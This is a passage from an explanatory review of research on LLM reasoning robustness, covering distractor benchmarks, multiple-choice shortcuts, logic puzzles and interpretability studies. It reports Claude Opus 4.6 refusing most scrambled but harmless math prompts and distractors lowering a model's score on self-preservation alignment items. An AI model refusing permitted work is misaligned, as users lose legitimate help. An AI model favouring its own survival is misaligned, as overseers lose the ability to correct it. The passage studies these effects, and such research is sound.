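| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names in a problem had little effect on accuracy. Changing the numbers lowered it more, and adding irrelevant clauses lowered it by far the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and got 185. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt did not generally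 help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated solution steps from their training data.

They were also struck by how much a model's score varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma 2 9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst. According to *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, chance alone produces variation of this size. If a model has a 79.1% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, which is larger than Gemma's 3.0.

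Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that this is the wrong comparison. They argued that a solver should get every version of a problem right if it understands the problem and every version wrong if it doesn't, at least when only the names change. Gemma 2 9B solved some original problems but failed renamed versions of them. Random sampling is unlikely to explain those failures, because the model ran at temperature zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that under their critics' assumptions, the drop in accuracy from the original problems to the new versions is not statistically significant.

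Their reply is a good argument for comparing results item by item, and the failures on renamed problems show a lack of robustness. But someone who reasons through every problem and occasionally makes a mistake would fail the same standard. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people make mistakes too, though they expect them to be very rare on arithmetic this easy. The disagreement is therefore about how many mistakes are compatible with reasoning, and the experiment did not test people, whose results could have settled it.

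The researchers also made some problems longer, for instance by adding a third price band and then a discount to a question about the cost of a phone call. Gemma 2 9B fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one extra clause and 41.8% with two, while o1-preview scored 95.4% with one and 94.0% with two. This is a less useful test of robustness because the extra clauses add calculations. Even a solver with a small, fixed chance of error at each step would do worse on the longer problems.

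### Larger numbers and too few originals

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (May 2026) reran the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the 25 models. Their statistical model gave each of the 100 problems its own level of difficulty, and they resampled whole problems 2,000 times to estimate uncertainty. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant drop. After a correction for making 20 comparisons, only phi-2, a small Microsoft model, still did, falling from 60.0% to 39.7%.

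The other models may also have been affected. Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20, by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. A drop of that size is hard to confirm because the design compares 50 new versions of each problem with a single original. More versions would not help much, since the original score would still depend on 100 questions. However, the 19 drops are not independent findings, because all the models answered the same questions and anything that made the new versions harder could have lowered all the scores.

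Larger numbers made the questions harder. An ICLR Blogposts article gives the example of a problem about 62 toys, whose template produces only totals between 100 and 500. It estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would do all three additions correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% with a range that includes the original ones. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9-point drop in the model's score in the 2024 study. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates are for a single template, but Długosz and colleagues compared all the numbers in the two sets of questions and found a clear shift towards larger ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly.

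Długosz and colleagues then adjusted for the size of the numbers in each question, and four of the eight significant drops stopped being significant. This does not show that larger numbers explain all four drops. The drop for the small model gemma-2b was no longer significant at the 5% level, but its odds ratio (the odds of a right answer on a new version divided by the odds on the original) rose only from 0.42 to 0.49.

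The evidence about phi-2 is more convincing. When the researchers asked it to write a short Python program and let the computer do the arithmetic, its score no longer dropped on the new versions (66.6%, compared with 63.0% on the originals). The model could evidently set up the calculation but often got the arithmetic wrong. Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic errors are not reasoning errors. That is sensible for a claim about reasoning, but a wrong total still counts as a failure of reliability, whatever caused it.

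Their results also differed surprisingly from the 2024 figures. Llama 3 8B scored 47.4% on the new versions, against 74.6% in the 2024 study. Model updates or small differences in the prompt may be responsible. But the 2024 study also lists 74.6% for the instruction-tuned version, although the two models had scored 61% and 74% on the original problems. One of the 74.6% entries may therefore be a copying error.

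The re-evaluation did not cover GSM-NoOp, which had produced the largest drops and the strongest claims. It also omitted the four OpenAI models and included no models above 30 billion parameters or newer than the original study. It therefore weakens the case that new names and numbers expose a lack of reasoning in small models from 2024, but it provides no evidence either way about irrelevant clauses or current models.

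### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a blog post, retested the effect of irrelevant clauses. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the post used new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6, which yielded 945 usable questions. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the drop in accuracy was almost the same as in 2024.

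Then they had GPT-5.5 judge whether each of the 945 clauses was truly irrelevant, and it accepted only 117 (12.4%). One accepted clause said that some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls, which can't affect a head count. A rejected one said that an item had a different price last month, which makes it unclear which price to use. On the 117 accepted questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

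The paper concludes that the models were making a reasonable guess about what the questioner meant. People usually mention a fact because it matters, so a solver who is told about a discount will tend to apply it. This explanation fits some of the original questions better than others. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items. Their answer of $39 instead of $60 is wrong on a strict reading, but understandable. It is harder to excuse o1-preview for reducing today's prices by 10% when another question asked what a customer should pay now and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year.

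In the audit, GPT-5.5 may have accepted mainly clauses that a language model can easily recognise as irrelevant, and other language models would be expected to handle those well. Claude Opus 4.6, which also judged the clauses, accepted 36%, and the two models agreed poorly (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.32). The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection, but human readers would be a better check. An evaluator could ask two people to answer every altered question and keep only the questions where both give the intended answer. With 117 questions, a true loss of two or three points would also be hard to detect.

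Even so, the post makes the original conclusion hard to defend for newer models. Researchers testing for distraction have to show that the added information is irrelevant before they count a changed answer as a failure, and nobody outside Apple can check that for GSM-NoOp.

### Unrelated and closely related documents

People who use models at work often supply far more than one stray clause, and their prompts may contain search results, old emails and earlier conversation. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, January 2026) introduced NoisyBench, which adds such material to 11 existing datasets. The datasets cover document search, reasoning, tool use and alignment, which here means social bias and questions about a model's self-awareness and wish to survive. NoisyBench uses three kinds of distractor: random documents, random chat histories, and "hard negatives", which are texts that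 a language model wrote to resemble the question closely.

Each of the seven models they tested did worse on average with every kind of distractor. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on seven of the 11 datasets, with the average over all 11 in the last row.

| Dataset | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Closely related text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
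| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| BBEH-Mini (varied reasoning puzzles) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| SealQA (search questions) | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| MultihopRAG (facts from several documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| TauBench retail (customer service) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| **Harmonic mean of all 11** | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

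The effect of distractors varied too much across benchmarks for a single score to describe this model's resistance to them. Adding closely related text lowered its score by 4.5 points on AIME, or one or two of the competition's 30 problems, and by 51 points on MultihopRAG. The SealQA score hardly changed under any condition, but a random chat history nearly halved the customer-service score.

The study's widely quoted drop of up to 80% depends heavily on the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to low scores. The figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with closely related distractors. On the retail customer-service tasks, the model scored 10.2% without distractors and 0.8% with them. That 0.8% accounts for more than 70% of the sum of reciprocals used to calculate the second mean. Without that dataset, the drop shrinks from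 about 81% to 51%. With arithmetic means of all 11 datasets, the drop is 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 29% instead of 38%. The distractors did serious harm by any of these calculations. The averages also mix two kinds of score, pass^k for the customer-service tasks and pass@k for everything else.

Lee and colleagues describe all three kinds of added text as noise. That description fits a random document, but a plausible document that supports a different answer may be conflicting evidence. Suppose a question asks when a company opened its Lyon factory, and one supplied document gives 2014 while an invented one gives 2016. Nothing in the prompt identifies the invented document, so a careful reader would report the conflict, and a marking rule that accepts only "2014" would count that as a failure. In a mathematics problem, by contrast, the solver can check a misleading hint by calculation.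 This difference could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro lost so little on AIME and so much on MultihopRAG.

Other models complicate the explanation. The larger DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse pattern, falling from 76.0 to 41.4 on AIME but only from 70.0 to 63.3 on MultihopRAG. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost less than five points on either benchmark. Reading the outputs would show whether a model treated the added text as true, flagged a conflict or ran out of space while checking. The filter that Lee and colleagues used does not settle this, because it targeted distractors that helped with the answer. It removed only 2.7% of the data, whereas GPT-5.5 rejected 87.6% in the audit of irrelevant clauses. The two filters targeted different faults, but the contrast suggests that a check for ambiguity would have removed more.

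Lee and colleagues also claim that merely random text can make models misaligned. The better support for this comes from their test of statements about self-preservation, where random chat lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7. They cite the model's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on the social-bias test, but that fall occurred with closely related text. On the same test, random documents lowered the score to 90.0 and random chat lowered it to 84.0.

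Giving agents tools such as document search and a calculator improved results when the input was clean but worsened them when it contained distractors. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agents accepted whatever the tools returned and carried early mistakes into later steps. An evaluator who tests an agent only on clean inputs could therefore choose the setup that does worse in practice.

### Scrambled text and refusals

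Another way to avoid ambiguity is to change only the form of the text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) applied 13 such changes to the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. Some are mild, such as inserting "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the letters of every word, alternate the words of two problems, or write the text into a grid along a zigzag path. A program can undo each change exactly, so no information is lost. For all but the double negation, the prompt also included the rule and an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it. Commercial models attempted each problem 8 times, and open models 16 times.

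GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among the open models, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, largely because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training leads it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to hide a forbidden request, although they did not test this.

On this evidence, the three commercial models therefore cannot be placed on a single scale of reasoning ability. For example, a model that solved 45 of 100 scrambled problems, got 3 wrong and refused 52 would have an accuracy of 45%, but it would have solved 94% of the problems it attempted. The first figure matters to a customer who needs all 100 answers, while the second is more relevant to mathematical ability, although the attempted problems may be the easier ones. Reports of variation tests should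 give right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Refusals and wrong answers also affect reliability differently in practice, because users notice a refusal at once but may miss a wrong answer.

A reversible change to a problem's text preserves the information but may make the problem harder. The researchers call the changes trivial for a person with pen and paper. But a language model's tokens often contain several letters, so picking out single characters is an extra task that has little to do with mathematics. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the zigzag ran along the rows and 65% when it ran down the columns. An evaluator could first measure how well models do the extra task by asking them only to recover the text, and then score the mathematics on the problems they recovered correctly.

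The length limit is another possible cause of failure. Each answer could use at most 32,000 tokens, and the researchers counted any run that reached the limit as wrong. Nemotron-7B used an average of 27,000 tokens on problems written around the edge of a rectangle and solved none of them, so many of its runs probably hit the limit. The researchers describe unproductive loops, so a higher limit might not have helped, but only a test would show that.

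One experiment used no scrambling. The model solved several unrelated problems in order within one prompt, and only its answer to the last was graded. The earlier problems and the model's own solutions to them served as distractors. Accuracy on the last problem fell for every open model tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, while the commercial models held up better. Starting a new conversation for each unrelated task is an easy precaution.

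These are the most recent results here for leading models, but they predate the systems released in the second half of 2026. They suggest that by spring 2026 the best models could handle most of the format changes that had caused smaller models to fail. They do not show how the same models would respond to misleading documents.

### Distractors in images

Images allow a cleaner version of the test, because an added detail can be visible and correct but irrelevant to the question. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, used an image generator to add such details to charts, diagrams and photographs. People inspected every picture and kept 506 in which the addition was factually correct, irrelevant to the question and unable to change the answer. Requiring the addition to be correct avoids much of the problem of conflicting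 evidence.

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1%, and GPT-4o's from 76.7% to 69.2%. Sun and colleagues also compared open models with versions given extra training in reasoning.

| Model | Clean images | With distractors | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning versions of it | 71.9–83.4 | 61.3–75.3 | 8.1–12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
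| Its reasoning version | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |

Every reasoning version lost more accuracy than the model it came from. Blurring the same 506 images, or damaging them in similar ways, produced no such pattern, so the extra loss does not seem to come from weaker visual perception. The differences are modest, however. For Qwen3-VL, the gap of 2.8 points is about 14 images, and the study ran each model only once per image.

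Sun and colleagues also searched the written answers for mentions of the added details. GPT-5 mentioned them in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones. The details may have misled it, or it may describe more of the picture when it is already struggling with a question. To distinguish these explanations, a tester has to vary the distractor and the amount of reasoning separately.

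## Separating resistance to distractors from reasoning

Evidence about a model's resistance to distractors is weak evidence about its reasoning, and vice versa, because a model can ignore distractors without reasoning, and distractors can mislead a model that reasons validly.

A model that remembers that plants absorb carbon dioxide during photosynthesis can answer a multiple-choice question about it without considering the other options. On other questions, a model might pick the right option because that option is the odd one out. Irrelevant text in a prompt may be just as easy to dismiss. For example, a model that checks contracts for missing clauses can skip an email about parking because of its topic.

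Suppose a model is asked when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:00, the journey takes three hours, and the train stops for 20 minutes on the way. The answer key gives 12:00, since the three hours include the stop. A model that answers 12:20 has assumed that the questioner mentioned the stop for a reason. Its arithmetic is correct, and its answer follows from that assumption. Critics of the GSM-NoOp test explained many wrong answers on it in the same way.

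### Answering from the options alone

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question, then tested it on held-out items.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% |
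| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% |

MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, but the model saw neither the images nor the questions. GoldenSwag, a subset of the older HellaSwag benchmark, was selected partly to remove such cues, yet the trained model did better on it than on HellaSwag (87%).

These results show that right and wrong options differ in ways a program can learn, but not that ordinary models rely on those differences. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given the options without the questions.

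Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models without any such training. Each model answered 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, seeing either the full question or only the answer options, with and without reasoning. All of them scored well above chance when they saw only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% this way on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions that mostly have four options.

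Reasoning helped models less when they guessed from the options alone than when they saw the full question. It significantly improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark with only the options, and in 25 or 27 with the full question (the paper gives both figures). Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort made its reasoning much longer but its guesses only slightly better.

### Inferring the missing question

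A model can use relevant knowledge to choose the right option without seeing the question. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to recycle, guess that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. The second approach uses much of the knowledge that the question was meant to test.

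Balepur, Desai and Rudinger looked for such strategies in 180 solutions that three models wrote for ARC items. Some solutions relied on shallow cues, but more recalled facts, eliminated false statements or inferred the question. When a solution guessed the question, the guess matched the real one in 83% of cases where the model chose the right option and 9% of cases where it chose a wrong one. The researchers could not rule out that models remembered some items from training, although no guess reproduced the original wording exactly.

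One ARC item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the answer without seeing the question by picking the only option that does not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. Repairing an item this way is more useful than discarding every item a model can guess.

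*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) automates the distinction. Three models see only the answer options, choose one, and guess the question. A judge model then compares their guesses with the original question. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models choose the right option but guess the wrong question. With GPT-5 as the judge, the tool's verdicts matched human labels 82% of the time, compared with 64% for a rule that never reports a shortcut.

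Models may be able to infer the question from the answer options, which weakens the charge that they cheat. The score is still not a good estimate of performance at work, because a client who asks a lawyer's model for advice does not supply four possible answers, one of which is correct.

### The correction for guessing

Examiners have a simple formula for removing the effect of guessing. Suppose a model can answer a share s of the questions without help from the options, and guesses on the rest with a success rate of g. Its accuracy is then a = s + (1 − s)g, which rearranges to

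s = (a − g) ÷ (1 − g)

If a model has 90% accuracy on four-option questions and its guesses are random, its accuracy after correcting for guessing is (0.90 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 86.7%. If it can score 55% from the options alone, without seeing the question, the corrected accuracy is (0.90 − 0.55) ÷ 0.45 = 77.8%.

The second figure is only a rough guide. It assumes that the options help equally on questions the model could and couldn't otherwise answer, but the most revealing options may belong to easy questions that the model would have answered anyway. The share of questions it could have answered without the options' help could range from 35% (90% − 55%), if none of the revealing options belong to such questions, to 90%, if all of them do. The choices-only score also includes items where the model inferred the question from the options, so subtracting it removes credit for some real knowledge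 as well as for tricks.

The formula is more useful for comparing benchmarks with different numbers of options. With g set to chance accuracy, the trained model's 39% on MMLU becomes 19%, and its 41% on MMLU-Pro becomes 34%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which made the questions harder but also made the right answers easier for a trained classifier to identify.

### The same questions with and without options

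An evaluator can avoid the correction by removing the options and measuring the difference. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, did this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks, using five presentations:

- the options without the question
- the question with its options, followed by reasoning
- the question alone, with a free-text answer
- the question alone for the reasoning, then the options for the final choice
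- versions in which "No other option is correct" replaced one of the options

The main measure is how much a model's score rises when it sees the answer options, beyond what random guessing would add. Suppose a model scores 92% with four options and 70% without them. Random guessing on the 30% it cannot solve would add 7.5 points, which leaves 14.5 points of the 22-point gain unexplained.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. OpenAI's o3 already scored 77.3% without options, so it had less room to improve. Reasoning models picked the option nearest to a calculated answer in about 23% of the cases where they were right with the options and wrong without them, so this strategy explained only part of the effect.

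It mattered a great deal whether a model reasoned before or after it saw the options. If it reasoned first and then gave only a letter, its multiple-choice score remained a good proxy for its free-text performance. Most reasoning models can't be tested this way because they start reasoning again when they see the options. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns reasoning off for the final choice. With that switch, they gained more from reasoning over the question and options together than any of the non-reasoning models did.

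The 30-to-40-point gap probably overstates how much the models use shortcuts. Some questions are unclear without their options, and Raman and colleagues removed these only by searching for phrases such as "which of the following" and for unfinished sentences, which left 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. Chandak and colleagues had people check whether questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond made sense without their options and had a single answer, and more than half failed. Automatic marking of free-text answers was also strict and may have rejected some correct answers because of their form.

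### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option in every question with "None of the other answers" and left the other options unchanged. They argue that a model cannot find this answer from memory, because its words have no connection with the question. The model has to reject each of the other options. The table shows percentage accuracy on the English version of MMLU.

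| Model | Original options | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 |

On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions, which they are unlikely to have seen in training.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% that random guessing would give, so the model must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the others". Sánchez Salido and colleagues note that this option is common in exams but rarely correct. Avoiding it is sensible in most tests, so the drop in accuracy reflects both this habit and any failure to reason. Under the education research rubric behind *BenchMarker*, question writers should not use such options at all.

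A high score would not prove reasoning either. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia and the options are Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "none of the others". It can choose correctly by recalling Canberra and checking that it isn't listed. Since the new option was right in every question, a program that always chose it would also score 100%.

The comparison between models is also difficult to interpret because the prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B reason by default. Their smaller losses may show the benefit of working through the options before answering, rather than a lasting difference in what the models can do. The evidence of memorization is mixed. Models that relied on remembered text should lose more in the language in which the questions first appeared, but the average losses were slightly larger in translation for both sets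 of questions.

Raman and colleagues used a better design, in which every question included the special option but it was correct in only one out of every k questions, where k is the number of options per question. DeepSeek-R1-70B chose the special option in 58% of the questions where it was correct, and 85% of the times it chose that option, it was right. The model therefore missed many cases but did not pick the option indiscriminately. When reasoning models saw only the options, they chose the special one 56% of the time, often after reasoning that it was a trick question.

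### Matching free-text answers

Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the answer options. In their method, answer matching, the tested model gets only the question and writes an answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the stored one. The second model doesn't have to work out whether the answer is correct, so its task is easier than that of a judge without an answer key.

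On the MATH benchmark, where a program can check the answers, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that compared responses with the stored answer agreed almost perfectly with the program (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.97). A much larger model that judged responses without the stored answer reached 0.72. Multiple-choice results for the same problems agreed only weakly with the program (0.26), mostly because models chose the right option for problems they could not solve without seeing the options.

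The researchers also had people grade 800 free-text responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Good matchers agreed with the human graders about as often as the graders agreed with each other. Without answer options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%, to at most 60% for mid-2025 models, and several models changed rank. Matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer solutions when they were given options.

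The method needs questions with only one correct answer, though the wording can vary. Filtering for these questions left a larger share of science and mathematics. The method is unsuitable for translations, summaries or proofs, and the researchers did not test whether a model could get the matcher to wrongly accept vague or multiple answers. Removing the answer options removes the shortcuts they provide, but a model can still produce a free-text answer from memory.

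### Varying depth and distractors separately

To separate reasoning from resistance to distractors, an evaluator needs new problems in which the numbers of steps and distractors can vary independently. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 2,880 such logic puzzles in *QMFOL*. The model has to say whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. One rule might be that every student who has passed the exam and taken the final course can graduate. Depth is the number of rules in the initial chain, and width is the number of extra "and" or "or" conditions.

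Each puzzle also contains between 0 and 20 distractor rules, which share terms with the real ones but cannot change the answer. A language model translated the logical formulas into English and back, and the researchers kept only the puzzles for which a theorem prover still gave the intended answer. Accuracy is given as a percentage of the 576 puzzles tested at each number of distractors.

| Model | No distractors | 20 distractors | Loss in points |
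|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1 | 96.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 87.9 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 92.4 | 89.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7 | 66.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 50.4 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1 | 54.7 | 13.4 |

Extra length does not explain the losses, at least for Qwen3-32B. When Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of unimportant text instead of distractor rules, the model still scored 75.7%.

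The same models resisted distractors much better when they reasoned, which suggests that the two abilities are linked. This is expected in these puzzles because a distractor rule mentions the same students and exams as the real rules, so a model can dismiss it only by working out what follows from it. Resisting such rules is better evidence of reasoning than resisting unrelated text, such as an email about parking. But switching reasoning off also changed other behaviour. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "unknown" to 88% of the puzzles whose correct answer was "false", so its low scores partly reflect a tendency to answer "unknown".

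Depth and width affected the models differently than distractors did. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning fell only 2.6 points with 20 distractors, but about 13% when puzzle depth and width both increased from 5 to 20. Qwen3.5-27B lost about 9% in each comparison. Qwen3.5-27B started with higher accuracy than DeepSeek-V3.2 but was easier to distract, so the models' ranking on one ability would not have predicted their ranking on the other.

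### A test that a constant answer could pass

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) also varies chain length and the number of distractors separately, and tests 16 models that people can run on their own computers. In one set of puzzles, each puzzle has a chain of 1 to 128 rules with meaningless names, such as "if X0 then X1". In another, each has a chain of four rules and 1 to 128 distractor rules about unrelated names. In a third, one premise contradicts the chain, and the expected answer is "indeterminate".

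Most models solved all or nearly all of the 128-step chains. Distractors moderately reduced some models' accuracy. For example, Phi-4-mini solved all 20 of the longest chains but only 16 of 20 puzzles with 128 distractors. On the contradictory puzzles, all seven models without reasoning training scored at or near 0%, while the nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

However, the correct answer was "true" for every puzzle in the first two sets and for none in the third. A program that always printed "true" would score 100%, 100% and 0%, almost exactly what the best non-reasoning models scored. Those models may well have followed the chains, but the design cannot show whether they did. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this and call for balanced answers.

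Another weakness of the contradictory puzzles is that the prompt never told the models to answer "indeterminate" when premises conflict. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "true" is also a defensible answer. The results show which models abstained, but not whether the others missed the conflict or detected it but lacked guidance on how to answer.

### Four patterns of results

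With balanced answers and checked distractors, varying both factors can produce four patterns.

| More distractors | More steps | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | The model can do this kind of reasoning, over the range tested, despite irrelevant material. |
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | The model filters well, but its ability to combine steps is limited. |
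| Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | The model can combine steps when it has only the facts it needs, but it selects facts poorly or reads the distractors as relevant. |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The model has both weaknesses, or one cause, such as a length limit, produces both drops. |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the QMFOL puzzles fit the first row, and those of DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning come close to the second. Phi-4-mini's results fit the third row, though 16 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy from 58% to 92%. Qwen3.5-27B's results fit the fourth row.

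The labels depend on the ranges the evaluator chose. Twenty distractors and 15 extra steps are not equally difficult, and a model that stays accurate with 20 distractors may fail with 200. A model that starts near 100% or near chance also has little room to show a difference.

The number of distractors and the length of the reasoning chain may also interact. If 20 distractors lower a model's score by 2 points on short chains and 20 points on long ones, the average loss would hide the most important finding, that distractors do much more harm on long chains. Evaluators should test distractors at every chain length and report the results for each combination. Even a model that does well on all of them may have learned a routine for this type of puzzle, so evaluators should limit their claims to tasks similar to those tested.

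### Marking the written steps

Accuracy patterns show where a model fails, and its written steps may show how. Nwadike and colleagues call steps valid if each is correct and consistent with the others and with the conclusion, and faithful if they reflect the information the model used to reach its answer. Steps can be valid but unfaithful, as when a model recalls the answer and then writes a flawless proof, or faithful but invalid, as when it accurately describes the bad argument it used.

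Computers can check some steps directly by recalculating sums, running a proof checker or repeating an agent's tool calls. For mathematics, the public dataset PRM800K contains human ratings of individual steps. Where no such check exists, evaluators can score steps against a written marking guide, though Nwadike and colleagues regard this as weaker evidence.

When a question contains distractors, the marker should record which facts the model used separately from what it did with them. In the train example, two models can both score zero on the final answer for different reasons. One answers 12:20 because it used a fact the examiner considered irrelevant, though it made no error afterwards. The other resists the distractor by ignoring the stop, but gets the sum wrong and answers 11:00.

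Zheng and colleagues found a real case of this kind by reading wrong answers to the QMFOL puzzles. One puzzle stated that every natural number is a multiple of 2 and asked whether it follows that no natural number is a Mersenne number. DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned that Mersenne numbers are always odd, so none can exist if every number is even, and answered "true". The answer key listed "unknown" because the premises did not define Mersenne numbers. The argument is valid once the definition is added, but the model broke the rule against using outside knowledge. The model got 17% of the mathematics puzzles wrong even though it solved puzzles with the same logical structure about food, animals and universities.

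Testing faithfulness requires an intervention. Suppose a model is asked how many uncracked eggs a shop has if it has 14 boxes of 6 eggs and 9 eggs are cracked. The model writes "14 × 6 = 84" and then "84 − 9 = 75". The tester changes 84 to 94 and lets the model continue from there. If it now answers 85, the answer depends on the written step. If it still answers 75, it may have ignored the step or corrected the mistake, so the tester has to read the continuation.

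Earlier experiments cited by Nwadike and colleagues found that answers often stayed the same when the written reasoning was changed substantially, even when errors were inserted. Other researchers reply that some faithfulness tests are too strict because they require a model to mention everything that influenced it. In the study by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, GPT-5 could predict another model's choice from that model's written reasoning more than 90% of the time, but the researchers still treated the reasoning as tentative evidence.

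### Looking inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can test where a distractor takes effect. Qu and Gomes did this for school mathematics problems with Llama-3.3-70B in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (September 2026). The model has 80 layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token.

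They used two main methods. A probe is a simple program trained to detect a particular kind of information in the activations, such as the numbers in the problem. In patching, researchers copy activations from one prompt into the model while it processes another, and see whether the answer changes. The results suggested four stages:

- Up to layer 22, the model abstracts from names and other details of the story.
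- By layer 36, it has planned which operations to use.
- At layer 40, it connects the problem's numbers to that plan.
- In the remaining layers, it calculates the answer.

Qu and Gomes then paired problems containing an irrelevant clause, which the model got wrong, with versions containing a harmless clause, which it got right. They copied the activations for the harmless version into the distracting one. Copying them at layers up to 22 fully restored support for the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. The clause had therefore misled the model while it was planning the operations, before it connected the numbers or calculated.

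They traced part of the effect to attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Doubling the output of 134 heads that worked against using the irrelevant clause corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen heads. Switching off these 134 heads and 163 others that favoured using the clause reduced accuracy to 2% on ordinary problems that the model had previously solved. Most of the resulting failures that two people examined involved wrong or missing operations.

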